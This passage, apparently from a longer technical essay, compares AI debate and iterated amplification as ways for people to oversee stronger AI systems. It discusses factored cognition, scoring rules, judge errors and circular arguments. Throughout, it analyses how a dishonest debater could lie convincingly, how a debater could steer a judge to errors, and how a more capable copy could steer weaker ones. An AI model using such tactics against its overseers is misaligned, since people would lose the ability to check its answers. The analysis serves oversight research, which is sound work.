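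Alice writes down the output of each of the $s$ operations, and Bob gives the number of one he says is wrong. The judge reads that number, which takes $\log_2 s$ bits, and then the operation's output and two inputs, which take three more bits.

The same method can shorten the judge's own reasoning. If judging a debate takes a long calculation, Alice can write out the calculation too, and Bob can point to an error in it. The paper uses this to prove that the problems debate can decide with the judge reading only $O(\log n)$ bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a polynomial-length hint that may depend on the question's length but not its content. Letting the judge choose at random what to read can lower the minimum number of bits by at most three.

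For an input of a million bits, the paper says that checking takes "only around 20 queries regardless of the computational complexity of the problem". This is too strong, because 20 is the minimum and the upper limit grows with the size of the circuit. For a circuit of $2^{40}$ operations, about a trillion, the limit is 43 bits, which is still very little to read.

The 43-bit result is good evidence that the amount of reading need not be the bottleneck, but it does not establish how much human time the judging will take. The judge in this model checks a logic operation by a fixed rule, whereas a person deciding whether a caffeine study is flawed may need hours for one judgement. The paper also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Alice would have to write down a trillion results. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power and questions about human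 values as open problems.

### How distillation avoids the full tree

Amplification carried out in full would need $q^d$ human judgements at the leaves, plus one for each question above them. Distillation avoids this by having the trained model answer the subquestions from the first split directly.

A tree with 20 levels and two subquestions under each question has over a million leaves. Each round of training adds one level, so the model reaches the top question after about 20 rounds, and each training example needs only one split and two subanswers. The number of rounds grows with the depth of the tree rather than the number of leaves.

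In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, these rounds blend into a continuous process. $X$ trains alongside $H'$, the model that imitates the person's decisions, and $H'$ has to keep learning because the subanswers it receives change as $X$ improves.

Producing one answer took 3 to 10 calls to both models. Training then used each answer about 10 times, so producing the answers took about as much computation as learning from them. Amplification therefore took roughly twice as much computation per question as ordinary supervised learning. It also took somewhat more training steps.

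Supervised learning took tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification consulted $H$ only 7,000 times for the permutation task and between 6,000 and 24,000 times across all five tasks. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more examples, but they expect learning to split questions to remain much easier than learning to answer them. A hand-written program played the part of $H$, so these figures do not measure human effort.

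$H$ also doesn't have to read everything a question depends on. For example, if asked to find the largest risks in a hundred-page design, $H$ can read small parts of it and delegate questions about the rest.

Training saves work only if the model is used for many questions and can apply what it has learned to questions whose trees nobody has worked through. Training on millions of examples can take more effort than working through one tree with a million leaves.

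### What the saving rests on

Distillation works only if the model's answers to subquestions are already good. The person combines these answers without breaking each subquestion down into its simplest parts. If an answer is wrong and the person doesn't notice, the model trains on a wrong answer to the larger question. The training questions must also cover all the subquestions that people will ask, and Christiano and colleagues make developers responsible for this.

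In the experiments, $X$ was always less accurate than the team it was imitating. The team was also slightly less accurate at each level than $X$ was one level below, because it needed several correct subanswers at once. These errors could compound. If $X$ copies the team correctly 99.9% of the time, each answer needs two correct subanswers, and mistakes are independent and never cancel out, accuracy would be about 94% after six levels but only 36% after ten. The experiments went better than this example might suggest, with models learning the tasks almost as quickly as they did from correct answers.

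In ordinary amplification, the honest system doesn't have to beat a dishonest opponent, as it does in debate, but there is also no opponent looking for wrong subanswers.

The procedures also differ in how much computation they need after training. In doubly-efficient debate, the models still debate each new question, without human judges, and the user trusts Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw. Alice must therefore carry out all $T$ steps each time. A model trained by amplification answers in a single pass, which takes much less computation if training has compressed those steps into the model. If the steps cannot be compressed, the doubly-efficient theorem can still apply, but the amplified model cannot reliably produce the answer.

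## Whether both need questions that can be broken down

All the savings in human work described so far depend on a plan or decomposition tree whose parts a person can check. The factored cognition hypothesis is that hard questions can generally be broken into such parts. Debate and amplification depend on different versions of this hypothesis, and one argument for debate is meant to work without it.

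### A tree that exists and a tree that a person can find

Shah distinguished two versions of the hypothesis in a comment on Abram Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. In the strong version, a person can answer any question correctly, either directly or by splitting it into subquestions and combining the subanswers.

The weak version requires only that every correct answer have a decomposition tree that supports it. A person must be able to verify the answer at every leaf. Higher up, they must be able to verify each answer, assuming the answers below it are correct. They must never accept a wrong answer when its subanswers are right.

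The proof that there are infinitely many primes has a tree that many people could verify but might not find themselves. Take any finite list of primes, multiply them together and add 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so its prime factors must be missing from the list. Somebody who remembers school mathematics can check each step. But Harth points out that many people who did not know the proof would never think to ask how to turn a finite list of primes into a new prime.

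HCH needs the strong version because everyone in its tree is a person who has to decide what to ask. Ordinary amplification needs it too, because the model learns from how people split questions. Debate needs only the weak version if the debaters are capable enough to find the tree themselves, which shifts that work from the person to the AI system.

Shah noted that the weak version might imply the strong one, because the people in HCH could try every possible way of splitting a question until one worked. Whether this implication holds depends on how much computation we let them use.

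### Harth's comparison of HCH with ideal debate

Harth made the difference more precise by describing an idealised form of debate. An explanation of a statement is a list of other statements, the last of which says that the rest imply the original statement. The first debater gives an answer and explains it. The second debater points to one statement in the explanation, the first explains it, and they repeat this until the first debater chooses to stop. The judge then tries to verify the last statement the second debater pointed to. A judge who is only 80% sure of it must side with the second debater.

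In the prime-counting example, the explanation for a total of 6 would be "four primes lie in 0–7", "two lie in 8–15" and "together these imply that six lie below 16". A challenger who thinks the ranges overlap can dispute the last statement, just as they could dispute the other two.

Let $D_0$ be the set of statements the judge can verify directly. Each later set adds the statements that have an explanation made up entirely of statements from the set before:

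$$D_k = D_{k-1} \cup \{\, s : \text{some explanation of } s \text{ lies entirely in } D_{k-1} \,\}.$$

If the judge can check single numbers and additions, then "13 is prime" is in $D_0$ and the total for 0–15 is in $D_4$. Harth proved that an honest first debater can win on a question exactly when the correct answer is in one of these sets.

- If the answer is in $D_k$, the first debater can explain it using only statements in $D_{k-1}$. Whatever the second debater points to, the debate reaches something the judge can verify within $k$ steps.
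- If the answer is in none of the sets, every explanation of it contains at least one statement that is also in none of them. The second debater can point to that statement every time, so the debate never reaches anything the judge can verify.

Harth's version of the hypothesis for debate is therefore that every question we care about has a correct answer in one of these sets. If this holds, an honest debater can win, but a dishonest one is guaranteed to lose only if every explanation of a false statement also contains a false statement and the judge never verifies a false statement.

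Harth could not find a similar condition for HCH. The people in HCH both look for explanations and judge them, so a formal account would have to describe how people come up with ideas. So the hypothesis for HCH is just that HCH answers every question correctly. Harth concluded that it makes no sense to speak of a single factored cognition hypothesis, and described ideal debate as roughly HCH with a helper that always supplies the right way to split a question.

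That helper can make a large difference. Suppose a correct answer has 10,000 possible explanations, and only one consists of statements a person can handle. A person who considers 100 of them at random has a 1% chance of finding it, while a debater who can search all 10,000 will always find it.

### Can people in HCH find good splits?

Harth doubted that questions could be broken down, because people usually find good subquestions by working on a problem for a while. Someone choosing a present for a friend may first list things connected to the friend's hobby, then realise that the friend would choose better versions herself, and only then ask what she likes but knows little about. That last question depends on the earlier answers.

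In Harth's simple model, each answered subquestion adds a fraction $c$ of the progress made so far, so $t$ subquestions multiply progress by $(1+c)^t$. A person in HCH has limited time but gets excellent answers. They might get 20 answers that each add 10%, which would multiply their progress by about 7. Someone thinking alone for years might gain only 1% from each answer, but 1,000 answers would multiply their progress by about 21,000.

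The person in HCH could ask for help choosing the next subquestion, as Christiano suggested for amplification. Harth expected this to be about as hard as solving the original problem. The person would also have to write down everything they had understood so far, and some of what people learn from experience is hard to put into a message.

Shah was not convinced. A tree with two subquestions under each question and 99 levels below the top contains about $10^{30}$ people, and amplification with perfect distillation could approximate it in 99 rounds. Shah did not expect reasoning on that scale to look like one person's thinking, and thought something closer to trying every possibility might work. Harth had ruled out such searches, arguing that a trained model could not reproduce them.

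So their disagreement is partly about distillation. If training can compress an enormous search for good ways to split a question, amplification needs little more than the weak version; otherwise, people have to find the splits themselves. Harth's objections to HCH don't apply to debate in the same way, because a debater can offer the judge a good split from the start. Harth still gave ideal debate only about a 60% chance of working, and noted that nobody could test that estimate.

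### Debate without a tree

Demski was unsure whether HCH gives good answers and whether debate approximates it, so he looked for a reason to trust debate that did not depend on either claim.

He began with an idea from the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong, who conjectured that if some future would badly violate a person's values, there is always a way to explain to that person why it is bad. Demski calls such an explanation a defeater. But an AI system trained to produce defeaters would also learn to produce convincing false ones, so he extended the conjecture to arguments. The full argument has four premises, some of which only became explicit when he discussed it with Shah:

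1. Every dishonest argument has an honest defeater. "Dishonest" here means manipulative: the argument convinces people when they first read it, although it is bad.
2. Honest arguments have no honest defeaters. They may still have dishonest ones that fool the judge for a while.
3. Debaters can find the defeaters that exist.
4. A player with no honest reply left does better to concede than to lie.

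If these hold, honesty is an equilibrium. A player facing an honest opponent gains nothing by lying, because the opponent will expose the lie on the next turn.

The premises require only that somebody can explain what is wrong with a bad argument, not that a correct answer can be split into parts. The judge evaluates each statement on its merits and does not have to trust claims about large computations just because nobody has challenged them.

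Demski imagines a person who wants a short route through many cities but approves any route the AI system calls "peaceful" or "democratic", without checking the distance. The person could have checked, and will correct the mistake once somebody explains it. Longer debates help this person by undoing manipulation, whereas in the PSPACE argument they let the judge settle harder questions. Demski therefore expected his version to reach only about NP.

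He suggested going further by training debaters until people could trust them, then letting the next judge consult them on subquestions. Repeating this would build larger and larger trees of subquestions, much as iterated amplification does. A debate that starts without factored cognition would therefore need it for harder questions.

### Paying the loser to stop

The fourth premise depends on how the game is scored. In ordinary debate, a player who has run out of honest replies will lose anyway, so another lie can't hurt their chances. If the judge finds the lie convincing and the debate ends there, the liar wins. Demski worried that two players could keep defeating each other's arguments, so that whoever spoke last would win.

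His solution was to score every statement as it is made. The judge assumes that nobody will refute the new statement and decides whether it defeats the previous one. If it does, the speaker gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. Conceding, or saying something unconvincing, scores 0. After each turn, the debate may stop at random.

In his example, someone finds $100 and asks what to do with it. One system suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that a kitten could make it harder to find another apartment, and suggests buying doughnuts for colleagues instead. This convinces the judge, so the first system loses 2 points and the second gains 1. The first then replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many doughnuts. This convinces the judge too, and the second system concedes, so both finish on −1.

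To see why the penalty is 2 points, suppose that the debate stops after any given turn with probability $p$, and that if it continues, the opponent will certainly refute a lie. With a penalty of only 1 point, a player who lies instead of conceding can expect to score

$$1 - (1 - p) = p,$$

which is always positive, so lying pays. With a penalty of 2 points, the expected score is

$$1 - 2(1 - p) = 2p - 1,$$

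which is negative unless the debate is more likely to stop than to continue. If $p$ is 10%, a lie is worth 0.1 points under the smaller penalty and −0.8 under the larger one.

The game is no longer zero-sum, which creates a new risk. Vojtech Kovarik, who had analysed debate in a similar way, warned that players may stop pointing out each other's flaws if the rules let them gain anything by cooperating. Demski accepted that this could happen in his game if the players were not already honest.

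Shah raised a related problem, in which the first player opens with a lie. The second player gains 1 point by refuting it, but then loses 2 if the first player defeats the refutation with another lie, which happens with probability $r$. Refuting the first lie therefore has an expected value of $1 - 2r$, which is positive only when $r$ is below one half. If $r is higher, the second player does better to concede, and the lie stands. Demski agreed that this was "really bad" and called keeping $r$ below one half in every case "a pretty high bar".

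### How the exchange with Shah ended

Shah first thought that Demski had not avoided factored cognition, because the premises about defeaters seemed to imply its weak version. If $B$ is the best defeater of answer $A$, and $C$ defeats $B$, these arguments and counterarguments already form a tree.

To use this tree, however, the judge has to trust that $B$ is the best defeater. The judge can trust this under optimal play, because a debater with a better defeater would have used it. Demski objected that the weak version requires a person to verify every leaf, and no person can verify that two debaters are playing optimally.

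He also gave a counterexample in which Plato ate fish for lunch two days before meeting Socrates. "Fish" is then the correct answer to a question about that lunch, but it has no tree because no surviving evidence supports it. Shah replied that we would want an AI system to answer that nobody can know. Demski then turned to questions that HCH could answer with a huge tree. The correct answer to one of these could still lose in his game, because its defender might not be able to give the judge enough reason to believe it.

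By the end, Shah conceded that the premises do not seem to imply the weak version, and Demski conceded that any benefit from dropping zero-sum scoring "requires, at best, some pretty weird assumptions".

His rule helps only if a losing player can nearly always find another convincing lie. But if that is true under optimal play, the judge cannot tell honest players from dishonest ones. Shah argued that no scoring rule based on the judge's verdicts can then make honesty the only equilibrium, and Demski agreed. If convincing lies run out, the honest player already gets the last word under ordinary zero-sum scoring.

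### Why arguments have to end

So the original worry about the last word really depends on whether arguments terminate. Demski illustrated this with a debater who claims that 2 + 2 = 5. The debater's reason is that 2 + 3 = 6, and 3 is one more than 2, so 2 + 2 must be one less than 6. Asked to defend 2 + 3 = 6, the debater says that 2 + 4 = 7, and so on forever. Each claim follows from the next, but the debater never reaches one that is true. (We have to imagine a judge who cannot add these numbers directly.)

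The weak version prevents this if the tree for the correct answer is finite and the opponent must always dispute part of it. Each dispute then moves the debate one level down the tree, until the honest player reaches a leaf that the judge can verify. Shah concluded that an honest first player always wins if the debate can last as long as necessary.

Both conditions are needed. Demski pointed out that a liar who is free to ignore the honest player's tree can keep the debate on an endless argument of their own. Shah replied that the rules could make the debate explore both players' arguments, though this would take twice the work.

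Debates also have to end. If a debate lasts $N$ rounds, the correct answer needs a tree with at most $N$ levels, and Shah thought that for some questions it presumably doesn't have one. Another commenter, who had helped write a recent set of debate rules, explained that with such a limit, an answer whose tree ends in time beats any answer whose tree does not, so the danger arises only for questions where no answer has a short enough tree.

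Demski thought it safest to assume that a sufficiently intelligent opponent could find a convincing objection to anything. He therefore relied on the training process. If honest defeaters are easier to find than dishonest ones, debaters may learn to be honest first and stay honest. This is close to debate's original assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

His argument shows that debate could help catch bad answers even when good answers have no complete tree. It does not show that debate would find the best answer, and it still depends on debaters who can find the flaws. Researchers at OpenAI had already described arguments whose flaws capable debaters may be unable to find.

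### Many weak pieces of evidence

Some questions have no decisive argument on either side. Suppose that historians want to know whether a certain author wrote an anonymous pamphlet. They have ten clues, such as unusual spellings, each 1.5 times as likely to appear if she wrote it as if she did not. If the odds start out even and the clues are independent, the odds that she wrote it become

$$1.5^{10} \approx 58 \text{ to } 1,$$

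or about 98%. Without one of the clues they would still be 38 to 1.

This question can be broken down into one subquestion per clue, and the agreed rule is to multiply the resulting figures. Amplification suits it fairly well, because the person at the top sees all ten figures and nobody has a reason to distort them.

Debate has more trouble with weak clues, because the opponent can pick any one of them and truthfully say that it proves very little. If debaters must state their confidence in each point, as Irving and colleagues proposed, this objection should fail, because the honest debater never claimed that one clue proved much. But the judge then has to accept that ten weak clues can add up to near certainty. Irving and colleagues say that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and that experiments are needed before anyone can be confident in such debates.

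Amplification loses this advantage if the clues have a hidden common source. Suppose all ten spellings came from the printer, who used them in everything the shop produced for this author and for some others. They would then count as roughly one clue, and the odds would be only 1.5 to 1. Someone evaluating a single spelling would not notice this, and the person at the top would have to think of asking whether the clues share a source. Checking just the pairs would take 45 comparisons. In a debate, an opponent who knows about the printer can settle the matter in one sentence.

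### Concepts the judge does not have

Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is a lemma on page 1,729. Bob says the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. The judge does not know what most of the words mean, so the debaters have to narrow the dispute to a step the judge can follow.

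Sometimes they can do this without explaining the concepts. In an example from the same paper, both debaters accept that the "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are both unique. Alice denies that the free functor is unique. Someone who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that the claims she has accepted together imply that it is.

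Harth gives a more detailed example from linear algebra. The task is to prove that for any operator $T$ on a seven-dimensional real space, $T^2 + T + I$ is not "nilpotent", meaning that applying it repeatedly never turns every vector into zero. One step of the proof is that

$$\lambda^2 + \lambda + 1 = \left(\lambda + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \tfrac{3}{4}.$$

If the opponent disputes this step, the judge needs only school algebra to check it. If the opponent disputes the claim that the operator has an eigenvector (a vector that it only stretches, shrinks or reverses), the judge can look up a theorem without understanding its proof. Only two of the seven claims in Harth's version require the judge to learn a concept from the field.

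Amplification has more difficulty here than debate. A person who doesn't know what "nilpotent" means can ask for a definition, but must then work out that eigenvectors would help. An expert sees this because they have solved many similar problems. In HCH, everyone has limited time and receives help only as text, so Harth expected people to have trouble learning skills that require many examples.

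A debate judge can't acquire those skills quickly either. But Harth argued that following an argument seems to require only a limited set of skills, however hard the argument was to find. Formal logic supports this for mathematics, because a few simple rules can check any formal proof. The case is weaker for concepts such as "fair" or "healthy", because debaters may disagree about what they cover and no formal rule can settle the disagreement.

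### Experts who cannot explain how they know

Debate and amplification can both use the judgement of an expert who is reliable but can't give reasons, provided that expert is the person in the procedure. Breaking down a question always ends with steps that people carry out without breaking them down further, and one of those steps could be a nurse judging at a glance that a patient is getting worse. Expertise that can't be explained is a problem when only the AI system has it.

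Board games show that such a skill can sometimes be tested without an explanation. Irving and colleagues noted that a spectator who cannot evaluate the moves in Go can still see who won, so a debate can test a move by playing the game to the end. Amplification can use the game similarly, by asking who would win after each possible move and choosing the best one. Neither procedure has an obvious advantage when such a test exists.

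Suppose a model has learned from millions of hospital records to recognise patients who are about to deteriorate, but neither the model nor anyone else can identify the signs it relies on. In amplification, the person asks about pulse, temperature and the other usual signs, and combines the answers into a conclusion. The model then learns to match that conclusion, so what it learned from the records goes unused.

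In a debate, the honest side says the patient will get worse but can give no reason. The other side says the patient is stable and lists several normal readings, all of them accurate. A sensible judge will probably choose the side with reasons, and the reward will then train the model to give the wrong answer. Debate therefore handles this case worse than amplification, because it can penalize a true answer that nobody can defend, whereas amplification only fails to learn it. The honest side would have an argument if it could find a way to test its prediction, such as checking it against past patients with similar readings and known outcomes.

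Irving and colleagues offer a partial remedy for questions that debate cannot settle. They would tell judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance, if the debater can show that the ignorance is justified. For example, if a debate can last only 100 moves, Alice might say that a game is too long to decide in that time. The debaters then play it, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay, and Alice is right if Bob has not won after 100 moves.

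In the hospital example, the honest debater could say that the normal readings do not settle the question and challenge the opponent to show that they do. The judge would then at least not accept a false reassurance. But debate becomes useless if claiming ignorance always wins. Irving and colleagues note that developers would notice debaters claiming ignorance too often, but might not notice debaters who should have admitted ignorance and got away with a confident answer.

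## Which procedure copes better with mistakes

Even when a question splits neatly, the people who judge the pieces get some of them wrong. Some mistakes are random, so the same person might answer correctly on a second try, while others are fixed and recur every time. A model can also learn a wrong answer that no person ever gave it. Debate and amplification handle each kind of mistake differently.

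### Random errors

Suppose a judge makes random mistakes in 1% of judgements. Counting the primes below 16 with the full tree takes 31 judgements, so the chance that all are correct is $0.99^{31}$, or about 73%. A debate takes five judgements (four additions and one check of a single number), so the chance is about 95%. The gap is much wider for a larger range.

| Numbers in the range | Chance of no mistake in the full tree | Chance of no mistake on one path |
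|---|---|---|
| 16 | 73% (31 judgements) | 95% (5 judgements) |
| 1,048,576 | practically zero (2,097,151 judgements) | 81% (21 judgements) |

In the larger tree, people would make about 21,000 mistakes, and the total would be right only if these happened to cancel out.

Training can tolerate more noise than these figures imply. Debaters learn to do whatever wins most often, so training still rewards honesty as long as honest debaters win more than half of their debates against liars. At a 1% error rate, the judge gets a whole path right more than half the time if the path has at most 68 judgements, which is enough for a tree with $2^{67}$ leaves.

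The table is unfair to amplification, however, because it assumes that nobody repeats a judgement. If three people judge each question independently and the majority decides, the result is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong. For an error rate of $\varepsilon$, the probability of this is

$$3\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon^3,$$

which is about 0.03% when $\varepsilon$ is 1%. The 31-node tree then has about a 99% chance of containing no mistakes. With nine votes per question, even the tree with 2,097,151 nodes has about a 97% chance. Voting can therefore fix random errors in either procedure, but the costs are very different. Nine votes per question in the large tree add up to nearly 19 million judgements, while three votes at each step of the debate take 63 judgements and give a 99.4% chance of no mistakes.

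Voting can also make the arguments themselves more robust. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) uses a majority-vote construction that goes back to John von Neumann to show that a claim with enough independent pieces of evidence has an argument that small errors cannot overturn.

In practice, amplification does not run the whole tree, and distillation averages out many random errors without a vote. The model can't predict which training answers contain random errors, so it does best by learning the usual answer. For example, a neural network can learn to recognise handwritten digits from data with 20 random labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than any particular wrong one.

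### Reliability amplification

Christiano was also concerned about a model that nearly always behaves well but occasionally does something harmful. If a team relies on ten of the model's decisions, each with a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is nearly 10%. Repeated rounds of amplification could push even a tiny initial chance of failure close to 100%.

He therefore proposed an extra step called reliability amplification, which gives up some capability to make failures rarer. In its simplest form, it works like this:

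1. Three copies of the model discuss what to do.
2. Each copy proposes an action.
3. Each copy votes for every proposal it approves of.
4. The procedure picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

If each of the three copies fails 1% of the time, at least two fail only about 0.03% of the time. Exactly one fails about 2.9% of the time, and the result then depends on whether the two good copies can recognise the bad proposal. If they can only pick one of the three proposals at random, the overall failure rate is still about 1%, so voting doesn't help. If they let the bad proposal through only one time in ten, the rate falls to about 0.3%.

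This step resembles debate because the copies criticise each other's proposals. But the copies themselves vote on the result, and none of them earns a reward for winning.

The vote only helps if the good copies can agree. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks an answer at random. Three copies will usually propose three different answers. If they have no way to tell which are good, voting cannot bring the failure rate below 1%. The copies also need similar abilities, since a much more capable malicious copy could steer the others towards harm too subtle for them to notice. Criticising proposals also takes time away from the task.

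Christiano expressed this trade-off as a condition. Suppose a round of ordinary amplification adds $\Delta'$ to the model's capability but multiplies its failure rate by $R'$. A round of reliability amplification divides the failure rate by $R$ but costs $\Delta$ in capability. The model can become both more capable and more reliable if

$$\frac{\Delta'}{\log R'} > \frac{\Delta}{\log R}.$$

For example, if $R'$ is 10 and $R$ is 3, about two reliability rounds undo the harm from one amplification round. Those two rounds must reduce capability by less than the amplification round added. Christiano thought this was plausible but far from certain.

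The calculation also assumes that the copies fail independently. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI outputs may be more correlated than human ones, because models share weights, data and training processes. Voting makes errors more likely on questions the model usually gets wrong. If the model gets a question wrong 90% of the time, a majority of three copies gets it wrong about 97% of the time.

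### When the judge always makes the same mistake

The number 1 is not prime, because a prime has exactly two divisors and 1 has only one, but many people think it is. If everyone in the tree makes this mistake, amplification counts seven primes below 16 instead of six.

Debate gives the same wrong answer. Suppose an honest debater says 6, counting four primes in 0–7 and two in 8–15. The opponent disputes the count for 0–7, then 0–3, then 0–1, until the honest debater has to claim that 1 is not prime. The judge disagrees, so the honest debater loses. A debater who says 7 can defend that answer whichever range the opponent disputes.

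We can prove that this happens for any fixed errors. Let $J$ be a judge who always gives the same answer to the same question and always combines the same subanswers in the same way. Let $v_J(x)$ be the answer the full tree would produce for question $x$ if $J$ judged every node. At a leaf, $v_J(x)$ is $J$'s own answer. Higher up, it is what $J$ gets by combining the answers to the subquestions.

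In the debate, Alice answers $x$ and gives an answer to each subquestion. $J$ checks whether these combine to give her answer, and Bob picks one to dispute. With optimal play, Alice wins exactly when her answer is $v_J(x)$:

- **At a leaf,** $J$ accepts only $J$'s own answer, which is $v_J(x)$.
- **If Alice's answer higher up is $v_J(x)$,** she can give the full tree's answer to every subquestion. $J$ accepts the combination, and whichever subanswer Bob disputes, Alice is again defending the full tree's answer, one level lower.
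- **If her answer is anything else,** either $J$ rejects the combination or at least one of her subanswers differs from the full tree's. Bob disputes that one, and Alice is again defending an answer that differs from the full tree's.

By induction, the result holds for trees of any depth. Alice's best opening in the debate is therefore the answer that full decomposition would give with the same judge, even when the judge's fixed errors make that answer wrong.

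The short path no longer protects the debate either, because a debater who knows what the judge believes can steer the debate to the one wrong leaf out of 16 every time. A random path would reach that leaf one time in 16.

Majority voting helps only if most judges are right. If 60% of people think 1 is prime, a random panel of three reaches the wrong verdict about 65% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 98% of the time. Irving and colleagues suggested majority votes as one remedy for belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They also suggested giving more weight to better judges, training judges, and finding out which questions people cannot judge with confidence.

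The proof assumes that nothing the debaters say can change the judge's mind about a given question, but in reality the opponent could explain the definition of a prime. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving described an experiment in which researchers sent employers pairs of CVs that were identical except that one had a white-sounding name and the other a black-sounding name. The CVs with white-sounding names got more replies. People using amplification could break the hiring decision into many parts, let the same bias affect each part, and never think to ask whether the name mattered. In debate, the opponent could point out the bias.

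Debate can correct a bias that the judge would recognise once someone pointed it out. In the proof's terms, the opponent corrects it by adding a question that was not in the original tree. An adversarial questioner could do the same in amplification. But a debater can also add questions or arguments that make the judge's bias worse.

### Two questions about one large computation

Irving made his comment about speeding up the evaluation of a large computation in reply to a question about fixed errors from Charlie Steiner, a commenter on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving. Steiner imagined a judge who always thinks positively worded claims are probable and negatively worded ones are not. In the post's version of debate, Alice splits the question into subclaims and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Steiner worried that Alice could choose wordings for which the judge's own estimates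 contradicted each other. Bob would lose if he agreed with the judge, because his estimates would be inconsistent, but he would also lose if he disagreed.

Irving replied that safety depends on two questions about the full computation, in which somebody takes every branch:

1. Is the full computation safe, even if it is slightly disturbed?
2. Does training produce one of these slightly disturbed versions?

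Systematic human bias can make the answer to the first question "no", and then even perfect training does not help. This fits the induction above, where optimal play reproduced the judge's mistake. The same two questions apply to amplification, where the full computation is HCH.

Irving called this a big issue. He was particularly concerned about organisations that plan to use these methods to supervise AI systems doing safety research, because people like to be optimistic that new safety schemes will work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* adds that training pressure concentrates an AI system's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. A post based on the same paper says that debate may not work for such research because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence. More generally, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues point out in *Confirmation Bias* that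 human biases can cause systematic errors in methods designed to help people check stronger models.

### Letting Bob overrule the judge

Irving thought it might still be possible to design debates that withstand some fixed errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, describes one such design. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, though nobody knows which ones. The design therefore lets Bob choose that fraction of questions and replace the human answers with his own. When both debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, Alice wins only if she has an argument that would survive any such set of errors.

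Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 papers support some conclusion, and Bob may overrule the judge on up to 10% of them. If the judge thinks that 66 papers support it, Bob can remove nine, leaving 57, which is still a majority. If the judge thinks that 55 do, Bob can reduce the number to 46, and Alice loses. Alice could never defend an exact count of primes under this rule, because Bob could change it by overruling the judge about a single number.

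It is hard to decide which set of questions the fraction should apply to. If it covers every question people might ordinarily receive, the few that matter to Alice's argument may be such a small share that Bob can overrule all of them. If it covers only the questions that come up in debates, people may be wrong far more often than $\varepsilon$, because trained debaters may have learned to lead them to the questions they get wrong. A low error rate on ordinary questions therefore does not show that the judge is reliable enough for debate.

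This may give ordinary amplification an advantage. Its questioner imitates people, so its questions should stay closer to those people normally ask. But a questioner with an adversarial reward would have the same reason as a debater to look for unusual questions.

Another problem is choosing $\varepsilon$ when nobody knows the correct answers. One suggestion in the discussion was to have larger and more expert teams check a sample. Another was to increase $\varepsilon$ until debate stopped being useful for the task, then reduce it slightly. The second method keeps the system useful but does not show that it is safe.

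### Errors that training never visits

Christiano's main argument for debate, as he explained in the discussion of the paper by Irving and colleagues, was that a debater can steer towards errors that amplification might never visit. Suppose a model has learned that 1,018,081 is prime, when in fact it is 1,009 times 1,009. A person who checked this leaf would catch the mistake, and amplification could then train the model on the correct answer. But in a tree of 2,097,151 nodes, training may never get there. If developers pick 10,000 nodes at random, the chance that a particular one is among them is

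$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{2{,}097{,}151}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.5\%.$$

They would need about 1.45 million random picks for a 50% chance. A debater who knew that this number made the total too high could lead the judge to it in 20 splits.

The problem for amplification is smaller than calculated if the model makes the same kind of mistake in many places. If one node in a thousand contains that mistake, 10,000 randomly chosen nodes will include about ten examples, and the model may learn to avoid it everywhere. Debate has a larger advantage when errors are rare and a single one can change the whole answer, as with the contract that one bad clause would ruin.

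But Bob is normally a copy of the same model as Alice, so he may also believe that 1,018,081 is prime and have no reason to dispute it. He might dispute it by chance during training, win, and learn to do it again, but he would first have to come across the number by chance, as amplification would. Christiano's argument is therefore much stronger when Alice is lying about something that Bob knows than when both have learned the same mistake.

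Bob may also be too weak to find the error. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving imagined a debate about whether any black swans exist, when there is exactly one in the world. Bob can win only by pointing to it, so if he can't find it, Alice can claim there are none and win. Some arguments have flaws that even very capable debaters cannot find.

Irving and colleagues suggested letting each debater see the other's activations, the numbers a neural network computes while producing a statement. They expected this to make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. Seeing activations would not help with a false belief that both debaters share.

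They also worried that both debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to point out lies because they no longer met any, and then lose to a debater that started lying again. Training against earlier versions of the model can sometimes prevent this cycle, but they knew of no theory that guarantees self-play will settle on optimal play.

### Arguments that go in a circle

A mistake can also survive because two wrong answers support each other. Shah gave an arithmetic example. Suppose the model says that 8 − 5 = 2 and that 2 + 5 = 8. A person who does not know either answer might check each equation by asking about the other. Both checks would succeed because the equations agree.

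In amplification, each training example shows only one split, so the person may never see the whole circle. Shah pointed out that HCH has the same problem if people lower in the tree do not know what those above them were asked:

1. The first person receives "What is 100 + 100?" and asks the second, "What is 2 × 100?"
2. The second person asks the third, "What is 100 + 100?"
3. The third person has no more help available and guesses 150.

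The second person passes 150 up to the first, who gives it as the final answer. Adding more levels does not help if people keep splitting the question in this way, because the final answer is still whatever the last person guesses.

Hubinger agreed that amplification requires people to split questions into smaller ones. Otherwise, several sets of answers can be consistent with the procedure, and whatever selects one of them strongly influences the result. For sums, people can require that every subquestion has fewer numbers to add. It is less clear what counts as smaller when historians trust each of two chronicles because it agrees with the other.

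The judge in a debate sees the whole line of argument, so when "What is 100 + 100?" comes up again, the opponent can point out that the argument has returned to its starting point. Shah thought this was a reason to prefer debate to amplification on this issue. It is a good reason, provided that the debate is long enough for the question to come up again.

Shah hoped that longer circles would at least end in a stalemate, since neither side could refute the other. The opponent could also say early on that the debate could not settle the question in the time available.

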